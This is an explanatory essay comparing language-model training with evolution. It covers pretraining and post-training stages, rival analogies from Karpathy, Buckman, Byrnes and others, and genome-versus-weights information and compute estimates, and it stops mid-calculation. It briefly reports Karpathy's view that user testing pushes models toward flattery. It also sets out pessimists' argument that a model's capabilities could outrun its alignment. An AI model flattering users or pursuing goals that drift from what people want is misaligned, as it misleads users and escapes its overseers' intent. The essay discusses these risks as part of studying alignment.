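# Pretraining as evolution: what a language model's weights inherit, and what that implies for AI alignment

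## What is being compared with what?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in two stages. In the first and longer stage, pretraining, a network acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of web pages, books and code. In the second, post-training, it learns most of how to behave with users, as developers adjust it further until it answers questions and follows instructions. Some researchers compare this to how animals get their abilities. Evolution shapes a species over millions of years, so each newborn arrives with instincts and a readiness to learn certain things, and the animal learns the rest during its life. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to evolution, and a freshly pretrained network is more like a newborn animal than a blank slate.

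### Tokens, weights and loss

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. For a long time, models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because the word reached them as a few chunks, without its spelling. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, gives the usual length of the list as 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

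The network is a very long calculation, and the numbers it applies to its input are its weights (or parameters). A modern model has billions of weights, which store whatever it has learned from its training data. Given a sequence of tokens, the network estimates the probability of each token on the list coming next. In Barolo's example, a model that has just processed "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and progressively less to thousands of others. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

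Pretraining uses the same prediction on text whose continuation already exists. Suppose the sentence in the training data goes on with "participants". The loss measures how badly the model did, and it depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p$$

With $p = 0.08$ the loss is about 3.6 bits. If the next word had been "students", at 3%, the loss would have been about 5.1 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and an untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 16.6 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, which small change would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. If the adjustments raised the probability of "participants" from 8% to 16%, the loss would fall to 2.6 bits,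 since each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by one bit. The right answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and pretraining can use enormous quantities of text.

### From random weights to an assistant

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes them in full for its Olmo models, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

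The 7-billion version starts with random weights and predicts text no better than chance. The developers pretrain it on 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, along with academic papers and computer code. They then train it on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, a phase they call midtraining. Finally, they train it on 50 billion tokens that include many long documents, so that it can handle up to about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is the base model.

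Pretraining prepares a base model only to continue text. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If GPT-3, an early base model, is asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were one entry in a list of such topics. Leike explained that the model predicts how the line would continue if it appeared on a random web page. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, replied to the same request: "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data.

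Olmo 3's post-training has three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on requests paired with good answers. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity that reuses the data, reports about 2.15 million examples for the Instruct version, the ordinary assistant. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. The second step, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers in which one is better, and shifts the weights to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them (by running the code, for example), and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports roughly 260,000 pairs for preference tuning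 and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's developers used a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They had people rank the model's answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the score.

Pretraining still takes most of the computing power, but the share used by post-training has grown. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's pretraining. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and about nine for post-training, though much of the nine went to waiting, testing and trying out settings. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to make an improved version. Based on their figures, that extra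 run alone used more than a tenth as much processor time as the main pretraining phase.

The training stages also overlap more than their names suggest. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training. The comparison between this base model and a newborn is therefore imperfect, because the model has already learned from some of the kinds of data used in post-training.

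A finished model can also adapt without any change to its weights. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a new task, or a document the model has never processed, its answers take account of them. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. In an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a researcher who was at OpenAI in its early years, compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but the answer is much better when the prompt includes the relevant chapter.

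### What an animal has at birth

Natural selection needs no designer or plan. Individuals of a species differ partly because they inherit different versions of the genome, the long DNA sequence that nearly every cell carries. Individuals whose versions help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so those versions become more common until, after enough generations, the whole species has them.

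The genome shapes behaviour indirectly. In an animal with a large brain, it is far too short to list the connections between brain cells. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) explains that the genome instead holds rules by which the brain wires itself as it grows, and he argues that these rules account for most of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned from examples, so the ability must come almost entirely from the way its body and nervous system grew. Biologists call such an ability innate, and they call a change in behaviour learned if it comes from the individual's own experience.

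Appearing early in life is one sign that a behaviour is innate, but some innate behaviours appear late, when a young animal could already have copied them from its parents. Having another species raise the young tests for copying. Zador describes such a test in closely related species of deer mice, whose burrows differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups reared by mothers of the other species grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, whom they had never watched.

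Selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) notes that young animals are most vulnerable in their first hours, days and weeks, and that those that survive this period are more likely to live long enough to breed. Zador makes the same point with two imaginary species. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. But where surroundings change within a single lifetime, a learned behaviour may do better than any fixed one. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are.

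That animal's tendency is an example of a prior, a built-in bias that makes some conclusions or behaviours easier to learn than others. Every learner needs one because data alone do not determine which conclusion to draw. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10 comes next, but a curve with five adjustable numbers (a polynomial of degree four) can pass through those four points and then go to 42, or anywhere else. To choose 10, the learner needs a preference for simple rules, such as straight lines, and must have it before seeing the data.

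Innate and learned parts usually work together. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain cells in their brains begin to form a map, each cell active when the rat is in a particular place. The ability to make the map is innate, but the rat learns its content, and the cells respond to new places whenever the rat enters a new environment.

### The two processes side by side

Zador describes a slow outer loop, in which evolution adjusts genomes over generations, and a fast inner loop nested within it, in which a single animal learns. The outer loop produces the animal's endowment, meaning the knowledge, skills and dispositions that a learner already has when the next stage of learning begins. The table compares this with the training of a language model.

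| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Natural selection, over many generations | Gradient descent, over trillions of tokens of text |
| What it shapes | The genome, and through it the brain | The network's weights, directly |
| What signal drives it | The number of offspring | The loss on each next token |
| What it passes on | A genome, from which each young animal grows a new brain | The complete set of weights, which developers can copy exactly |
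| What comes after | Learning within a lifetime | Post-training, which goes on changing the weights, and in-context learning, which does not |

Some rows fit better than others. Evolution's signal is crude, because selection depends on little more than how many young an animal leaves over its whole life. Pretraining gets a separate measurement for each of trillions of tokens and uses each one to correct the weights in detail. It also rewards the closest possible imitation of text that people wrote, whereas evolution gives an animal no model answer to copy. Karpathy, who half-accepts the comparison and calls pretraining "crappy evolution", gives this difference as his reason for being wary of likening models to animals.

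Zador himself stresses the difference in the row on what passes from one stage to the next. When engineers reuse a trained network for a new task, they usually carry over all or many of its connections. An animal inherits only what its genome can encode. He suspects that this limit helps, because it favours general rules, which are more likely than detailed solutions to work in new circumstances. If he is right, a model inherits more from pretraining than an animal does from evolution, but possibly in a less useful form. The last row lists two candidates for the model and one for the animal, and researchers disagree about which of the two corresponds to a lifetime.

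### Alignment

The InstructGPT paper defines aligning a language model as training it to act in accordance with the user's intention. GPT-3 failed by that standard even when it predicted text very well, because OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on the internet and its customers wanted help with tasks. The definition doesn't settle whose intentions count. OpenAI acknowledged that its method fits the model to the preferences of the people who wrote and ranked the examples, and to the instructions its researchers gave them, and that broader groups may not share those preferences. Discussions of AI risk use "aligned" more broadly, to mean that an AI system's aims and conduct match what people want of it, and will still match when it becomes far more capable and meets situations its training did not cover.

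The comparison with evolution matters for alignment because, if it holds, many of a model's dispositions are already in place before developers begin to correct them, and human evolution, the one completed case of such a process, is evidence about how the correction might go. Pessimists note that evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who pursue many other things, and they expect an AI's capabilities to outrun its alignment in much the same way. Optimists reply that a model pretrained on human writing starts out close to human concepts and values, an advantage evolution never had.

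## Which stage of training do people match with evolution?

People who compare language models with animals disagree about which part of a model's training corresponds to evolution and which to a lifetime. Karpathy matches pretraining with evolution and post-training with the lifetime. Others agree with him about pretraining but match the lifetime with in-context learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, counts all training of the weights as lifetime learning and says the engineers who write the code play the role of evolution. Some people take positions in between. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that pretraining has any human counterpart.

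The comparison between training and evolution is older than chatbots. Zador (2019) observed that training a network on labelled examples extracts regularities that animals get from evolution and learning combined. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". *Direct Fit to Nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) described evolution as a blind fitting process and proposed that brains, like artificial networks, learn by brute-force fitting to large numbers of examples. Neither paper settles which stage of a chatbot's training corresponds to evolution, and on the view in *Direct Fit to Nature* every stage would somewhat resemble it.

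### Pretraining as evolution, post-training as a lifetime

Karpathy set out his version in October 2025, after listening to Patel interview Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants AI to learn from its own experience of the world, as he thinks animals do, without first imitating a vast amount of human text. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replies that animals don't start from nothing either. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do that if it began like an untrained network in reinforcement learning, twitching its muscles at random until something worked. Its brain must therefore start in a useful state, which evolution has encoded in its DNA. A network with billions of random weights also needs a useful starting state. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but internet documents are plentiful, and imitating them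 brings the network to a point where reinforcement learning can take over. This is why Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

He gave Patel the example of an early agent he worked on at OpenAI, which was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started out pressing keys more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train agents for the same job with more success, but they start from a language model. Pretraining did for these agents roughly what Karpathy thinks evolution did for the zebra.

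Karpathy takes the comparison no further than that. He thinks models trained by imitation are not animals, and he calls them ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from humanity's documents. *The space of minds* compares the pressures on each. Animals evolved in physical danger and in groups, which gave them fear, a drive for status and a lot of brainpower for working out what others are thinking. A model first learns to imitate any kind of text. Reinforcement learning then pushes it to guess what task it faces and collect the reward, and large-scale tests on users push it towards whatever wins approval, including flattery. A model can also be bad at one odd task, such as counting letters, without consequence, while an animal that fails at any of its many tasks may die. Karpathy thinks this is why animals' abilities are more even. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or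 they might stay as different from them as planes are from birds. He puts his uncertainty about all this in double-digit percentages.

Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. Each brain has to grow from a short genome and then learn, while a base model is already a finished network. Karpathy conceded that evolution must compress drastically and that DNA must encode learning algorithms. But he replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for general skills, including in-context learning. He would like to keep the circuits and drop most of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember and so cope badly with anything unlike the internet. A network like that would be much closer to what Patel thinks evolution provides. For now, pretraining passes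 on both together, and Patel's objection holds for the facts.

The other half of this comparison, which matches post-training with an animal's lifetime, is weaker, and Karpathy himself gives some of the reasons. He thinks animals use little reinforcement learning except for physical skills like throwing a ball through a hoop, and that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. He also agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn by supervised training, which forces the learner's output to match a given answer. A young animal may watch its mother, but she doesn't move its limbs for it. The first step of post-training is this kind of supervised training.

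### Pretraining as evolution, the prompt as a lifetime

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* starts from four differences between training a network and human learning. Training ends before anyone uses the model, whereas people keep learning. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than any person encounters. Fine-tuning a model on a new skill takes a large dataset, while people can pick one up from an explanation or a few examples. Fine-tuning on one skill can also ruin another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, while people lose skills gradually. Buckman concludes that people have been comparing the wrong things, though some critics take these differences to mean that the whole method is inadequate. If gradient descent is evolution, Buckman argues, nobody should expect it to be fast or efficient, and the better match for human learning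 is how a model uses its prompt. A model can take in new information from the prompt in real time, on a small number of processors, and pick up a task from a few examples.

Under this assignment, post-training also counts as evolution, since it works by gradient descent. Karpathy instead treats reinforcement learning as the later stage.

Buckman adds a mathematical link. Under certain assumptions, he notes, the expected change in any trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degrees, has a standard equation of this kind. Here it is beside the update that gradient descent makes to a network's weights $w$:

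$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W \qquad\qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,\nabla L$$

On the left, $\bar z$ is the population's average value for each trait, $\bar W$ is its average fitness, and $G$ measures its heritable variation. On the right, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Both processes take small steps that bring immediate improvement, regardless of where later steps lead. But selection can change a trait only if members of the population differ heritably in it (otherwise the relevant part of $G$ is zero), while gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step. The resemblance also does little to favour Buckman's assignment over the others. If brains learn by small local improvements too, as Hasson's group proposed, gradient descent resembles lifetime learning for the same reason that it resembles evolution.

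In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026) also describe training as evolution. They treat the random starting weights as the first variation, each gradient step as a small mutation, and prediction error as selection. Learning from human feedback is then a further filter, like sexual selection. They make the comparison in response to a debate about how children acquire grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children work out more grammar than the speech around them could teach, so they must be born with some of it. Dutch speakers, for instance, shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das" in "das goed" ("that's good"), but never at the end of "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"), and no parent explains the difference. Some researchers now reply that language models master grammar with no innate help, so children could too. But if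 a model's training is evolution rather than learning, as van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue, its success with grammar is not evidence about how children acquire it.

This is hard to accept given their own definition of evolution as blind variation and environmental selection, acting on populations over generations. A gradient step isn't blind, because the algorithm calculates it to reduce the loss, and developers usually train one network, not a population. Their argument from timescale is also weak. They estimate that a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT, and say that this approaches the scale of evolution. But 2,855 years is about a hundred human generations, and they say language took tens to hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. They also claim that a model goes through more "generations" than there have been in the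 history of life. Developers usually combine millions of tokens into each update, so a run on a few trillion tokens takes roughly a million updates. Microbes dividing once a day for three billion years would have gone through about a trillion generations.

If training has given models something like innate grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data and struggle with an artificial language designed to break the rules that all human languages share. This prediction could be tested. A positive result would show that pretraining leaves a strong prior for human-like languages. It wouldn't show that pretraining is more like evolution than learning, since a person who has learned several languages might also find the next one easier.

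In the Karpathy interview, Patel said models seem most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake partway through an answer and back up, which happens in context. He argued that gradient descent produced this ability but that the ability works by some other process, just as evolution produced human learning, which doesn't work by natural selection. Karpathy agreed only in part. He recalled research in which a network received pairs of numbers lying on a line and had to predict the next value, and its inner workings somewhat resembled gradient descent. In-context learning might therefore be a small version of the process that created it, though he stressed that nobody knows. If it is, the two processes would work in similar ways, but one would still have produced the other.

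This match also matters most to pessimists. Quintin Pope, who rejects their argument, summarises it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. They argue that evolution built a human learner that went on to gain abilities much faster than evolution could, and that gradient descent will build an inner learner that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can.

### Training as a lifetime, engineers as evolution

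In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects people themselves to design the learning algorithm that leads to AGI, meaning an AI with general abilities like a person's. He argues against the forecast that an automated search will do the real design work, as evolution did for the human brain, and find an algorithm that can think and learn by itself while its makers have little idea how it works. He instead compares human development to a program trained to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime to the training, and the adult to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution, which makes the process, in his words, "intelligent design, not evolution".

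He argues this partly from history, since people invented every well-known learning algorithm and automated search has at most adjusted some settings. He also argues from principle that automated search is the best way to make a program that needs little compute to run but is very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. That program runs in a fraction of a second, yet it has to cope with trucks of every shape and colour. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but work by a few simple principles. So it makes sense for people to write the learning algorithm and for that algorithm to find everything else.

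In-context learning is an awkward case for Byrnes, since an automated search did find it. He acknowledged this in an update to the essay, writing that GPT-3 "sorta" learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, but he doubted that this would be enough for AGI by itself. He argued that a person constantly revises what they know while working on a problem, so that what they learn in the first few minutes changes how they think in the next few, and that GPT-3 doesn't work like this. Models now handle prompts of up to a million tokens and adapt a good deal to what is in them, so the exception is bigger now than when he wrote.

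Byrnes explains the zebra differently because he has a different view of the brain. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, is useless at birth and must learn everything it does, like a network with random weights. The genome supplies this part with its learning rules, its large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns. Instincts come from the rest of the brain, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. On this view, the newborn zebra runs because of circuits that evolution built, while most of its brain hasn't yet learned to do anything useful. This explanation requires evolution to have provided a few working circuits and a good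 learning algorithm, rather than the good starting values for billions of connections that Karpathy's explanation requires.

The evidence is hard to interpret. Byrnes cites researchers who find that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth and slowly takes over during the first year and beyond. But an apparently innate behaviour in a three-month-old could be learned, since the baby has already had about four million waking seconds of experience. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating adults or just reacting to anything interesting. Byrnes isn't sure how mainstream his hypothesis is, but Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports it. Its author has suspected since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error, like a network's loss) to train different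 parts of the cortex. Engineers also choose the measure of error before training starts.

### In between, or nowhere

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that pretraining sits somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He was trying to explain why models need trillions of tokens when people don't. People get many of their priors from evolution, while a model starts as random weights, so pretraining has to do some of the work of both evolution and a lifetime of learning. He put reinforcement learning in the same middle position, and said that treating it as different from pretraining here was a distraction. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

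Patel asked Amodei why companies spend so much on training models to use particular programs, such as Slack, if the evolution-like stage is allowed to be wasteful and in-context learning gives an agent that learns on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalise rather than to learn a list of skills. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet and began to generalise. He expects the same from a broader range of reinforcement learning tasks. His reply implies that in-context learning can't yet do everything that learning over a human lifetime does.

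Sutskever went further in November 2025, telling Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel suggested two, the first 13 to 18 years of a person's life and the three billion years of evolution. Sutskever granted that pretraining resembles both and is meant to play the role of both, but he thought the differences were large. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

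Sutskever thought evolution might have an edge as well. He remembered reading about a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever interprets this to mean that emotions act as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going that is available long before the final result. Evolution seems to have built one into people, and it isn't obvious to him that pretraining on text would produce one. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence, but it suggests something specific that evolution provides and pretraining might not.

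### How well each assignment fits

We can check each assignment against animals on four points: what one stage passes on to the next, how often the earlier stage can change in response to the later one, what signal drives that change, and what the later stage can alter.

Pretraining is a poor match for evolution on the first point, because it passes on a whole network and evolution passes on only a genome. Byrnes's version fits much better, because code, like a genome, is short and contains a learning procedure with almost no knowledge about the world.

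In biology, selection acts on how whole lifetimes turn out, learning included, so each generation can improve the species' ability to learn. If post-training is the lifetime, this feedback is missing, because pretraining ends before post-training begins. The feedback does exist if in-context learning is the lifetime. During pretraining the model predicts the later tokens of a document from the earlier ones, so weights that make better use of the earlier text get a lower loss. Each training document works like a very short lifetime, and gradient descent adjusts the weights after every batch. In Byrnes's version, engineers also revise their code after seeing how a training run turned out, although they can do far fewer full-sized runs than evolution had generations.

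Pretraining's signal is also a poor match for evolution's, since its corrections are far more detailed than anything selection provides. Engineers judge a finished system by cruder measures that are closer to selection, such as test scores, running costs and whether customers like it. Karpathy says that "commercial evolution" shapes models more than biological evolution does, which fits Byrnes's assignment better than Karpathy's own. Unlike evolution, though, engineers can work out why a model failed and plan a fix. As for the later stage, reinforcement learning uses rewards, as an animal's trial and error does, while in-context learning has no reward signal of its own.

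An animal's experience changes its brain but not its genome. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining produced, as if experience could edit an animal's DNA. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, as the analogy requires, but its results disappear with the prompt, while people keep what they learn for years. Training in Byrnes's sense can change every weight but leaves the code unchanged, just as experience leaves the genome unchanged.

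Byrnes's assignment fits best overall, but under it a model starts with nothing like a newborn's working instincts, and its "lifetime" includes trillions of tokens. Byrnes and Karpathy can both be right, because Byrnes describes how the parts are arranged and Karpathy describes what pretraining is for, which is giving later learning somewhere to start. Amodei's middle position predicts most of these mismatches, but for the same reason it gives little guidance about what to expect from a model. The choice also affects what we can learn about alignment from human evolution. If pretraining is evolution, the fact that people don't pursue reproduction above all else is a warning about what gradient descent produces. If Byrnes is right, it is a warning about how hard it is for engineers to choose a training signal, and the way people acquire values as they grow up would be closer evidence of how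 training shapes a model's values.

| Assignment | What is passed on | How often the earlier stage can respond to the later one | Signal | What the later stage can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution, post-training as a lifetime | Poor: a finished network, where evolution passes on a recipe | Poor: pretraining ends before post-training starts | Poor for pretraining, fair for reinforcement learning | Poor: post-training rewrites the inherited weights |
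| Pretraining as evolution, in-context learning as a lifetime | Poor, for the same reason | Good: every training document tests adaptation | Poor: detailed correction, and no reward within the prompt | Fair: the weights stay fixed, but nothing learned lasts |
| All weight training as a lifetime, engineers as evolution | Good: short code that contains a way of learning | Fair: engineers revise the code between runs, but make few full runs | Fair: crude overall results, but engineers plan their changes | Good: training changes the weights and leaves the code alone |
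| Pretraining between evolution and learning | Fair: the weights hold both general priors and detailed knowledge | Unclear: the position doesn't specify one | Unclear, for the same reason | Fair: later training changes the weights, and the prompt doesn't |

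## How much information do a genome and a set of weights carry?

Each animal starts life from a genome, and post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced. Both are long strings of symbols, so we can use the same units to measure how much information each could hold.

### Counting the bits

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Picking one of four takes 2 bits, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters (strictly base pairs, because each letter has a fixed partner on the opposite strand):

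$$3\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs}\times 2\ \text{bits}=6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Zador estimates that the human genome can hold at most about 1 gigabyte of information, roughly as much as an hour of streaming video. People often quote 3 gigabytes, as Patel did when he interviewed Karpathy, but that is the size of the genome as a text file, which uses 8 bits for each letter. A person inherits two copies of the genome, but they match at about 999 of every 1,000 positions, so the second copy adds little.

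Much of the genome also has no known function. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. Other stretches control when and where cells make those proteins, and biologists dispute how much of the rest matters. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves about a tenth of the human genome. By that estimate, the functional part is about 75 megabytes, which includes the instructions for building the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.

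Zador estimates that the brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, a synapse being a connection from one neuron to another. To record where one synapse leads, you have to pick one neuron out of $10^{11}$, which takes about 37 bits:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses}\times 37\ \text{bits}=3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}\approx 460\ \text{terabytes}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, without counting the few extra bits needed for the strength of each synapse. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex and still find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

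The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a complete list of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is nearly the same in every individual of an inbred strain, as we would expect if the genome listed the connections.

The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That is nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome and about 1/3,300 of the space needed to list the brain's connections. The second comparison mixes two kinds of information. Each weight's 16 bits record the strength of a connection, because engineers decide in advance which parts of the network connect, whereas Zador's 37 bits record a connection's destination. Counting connections gives a similar gap, since the brain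 has about 1,400 times as many synapses as this model has weights.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the worm *C. elegans* | 302 × 302 possible connections, 1 bit each | 11 kilobytes |
| Human genome, if a tenth is functional | 300 million base pairs × 2 bits | 75 megabytes |
| Human genome, in full | 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 0.75 gigabytes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 70 billion × 16 bits | 140 gigabytes |
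| Wiring of the human brain | 100 trillion synapses × 37 bits | 460,000 gigabytes |

If the genome's counterpart is the engineers' code, as Byrnes argues, then the genome carries more information than its counterpart. A program that defines and trains a language model can be a few thousand lines long, far smaller than even the functional part of a genome. The genome therefore has room for things the code doesn't contain, such as the circuit that makes a mouse run from a bird.

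### Why storage isn't the same as learning

Patel also compared how much a model stores for each token it processes in pretraining and for each token in its prompt. His figures for Llama 3 hold up. He gave the training text as about 15 trillion tokens, so

$$\frac{1.12\times10^{12}\ \text{bits of weights}}{1.5\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.07\ \text{bits per token}$$

A model handles its prompt differently. Its calculation consists of many layers, one after another, and each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token in the prompt so that the model can use them when it processes later tokens. Engineers call this store the KV cache. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 has 80 layers, and each list has 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes each:

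$$80\times 2\times 1{,}024\times 2\ \text{bytes}=327{,}680\ \text{bytes}=320\ \text{kilobytes per token}$$

This is about 2.6 million bits, which is 35 million times the figure for pretraining. Patel wondered whether the difference helps explain why models seem more intelligent when they work with material in the prompt.

It may do, but the ratio compares storage space, and nearly all the space in the cache holds no new information. The cache depends only on the weights and the text of the prompt, so anyone who has both can rebuild it exactly. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. A token of ordinary prose carries far fewer, because a good model can partly predict it. The prompt therefore supplies at most about 230 times as much information per token as the weights could have kept from pretraining. The remaining factor of about 150,000 is the space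 the model needs to keep each token ready for use, along with what it has worked out about that token from the weights.

The 0.07 bits is also an upper limit, since a network with random weights takes up the same 140 gigabytes and has learned nothing. Even trained networks contain many weights they barely need. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that a standard technique called pruning can remove 90% of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy. The figure is also an average, and the amount a model retains varies widely between texts. A model may be able to recite a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages, while a forum post that appears once may leave almost no trace.

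We should treat the 460 terabytes with the same caution. Listing an arbitrary set of connections would take that much, but a brain's wiring isn't arbitrary. Zador points out that a single rule, connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, could wire a grid-shaped nervous system of any size. His more interesting example is the rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That one-sentence rule specifies a network with a huge number of connections, but finding the network takes an enormous amount of computation. A short description can therefore produce something complicated if enough computation goes into carrying it out.

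### How much computation went into each

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to measure that work for the human brain. Her 2020 draft report forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a summary of it in 2022. Her unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For evolution she assumed about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, with the average one doing as much computation as a tiny worm, or about $10^{4}$ FLOP a second. Neurons have existed for very roughly $10^{16}$ seconds:

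$$10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second}\times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A later post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, calculated upper limits from the energy animals use. It arrived at $2\times10^{40}$ by counting calories and $6\times10^{40}$ by counting the energy brains use. Both are close to Cotra's figure, given how crude the methods are. Critics have objected that her estimate covers only the animals, and that rerunning evolution would also require simulating their environment.

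To estimate the computation in one lifetime, she began with $10^{15}$ FLOP a second for an adult brain. This is roughly the median estimate in a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and it is highly uncertain. Thirty years is about $10^{9}$ seconds, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI gives her final figure as about $10^{28}$. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021) explains most of the difference. She multiplied by about 1,000, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then ruled out the lowest values.

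Byrnes thinks the multiplication counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted what neurons do into computer operations. He would instead multiply by much less than one, because simulating neurons is like having a laptop multiply two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, when it could multiply them directly. His argument assumes that someone discovers how the brain's learning algorithm works, which nobody has yet done. For comparing a model with a person, the unadjusted $10^{24}$ is the better number, because it estimates what a brain does, while the larger number forecasts what a computer would need.

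The cost of a training run is easier to work out. Running a network on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 this gives

$$6\times(7\times10^{10}\ \text{weights})\times(1.5\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens})\approx 6\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

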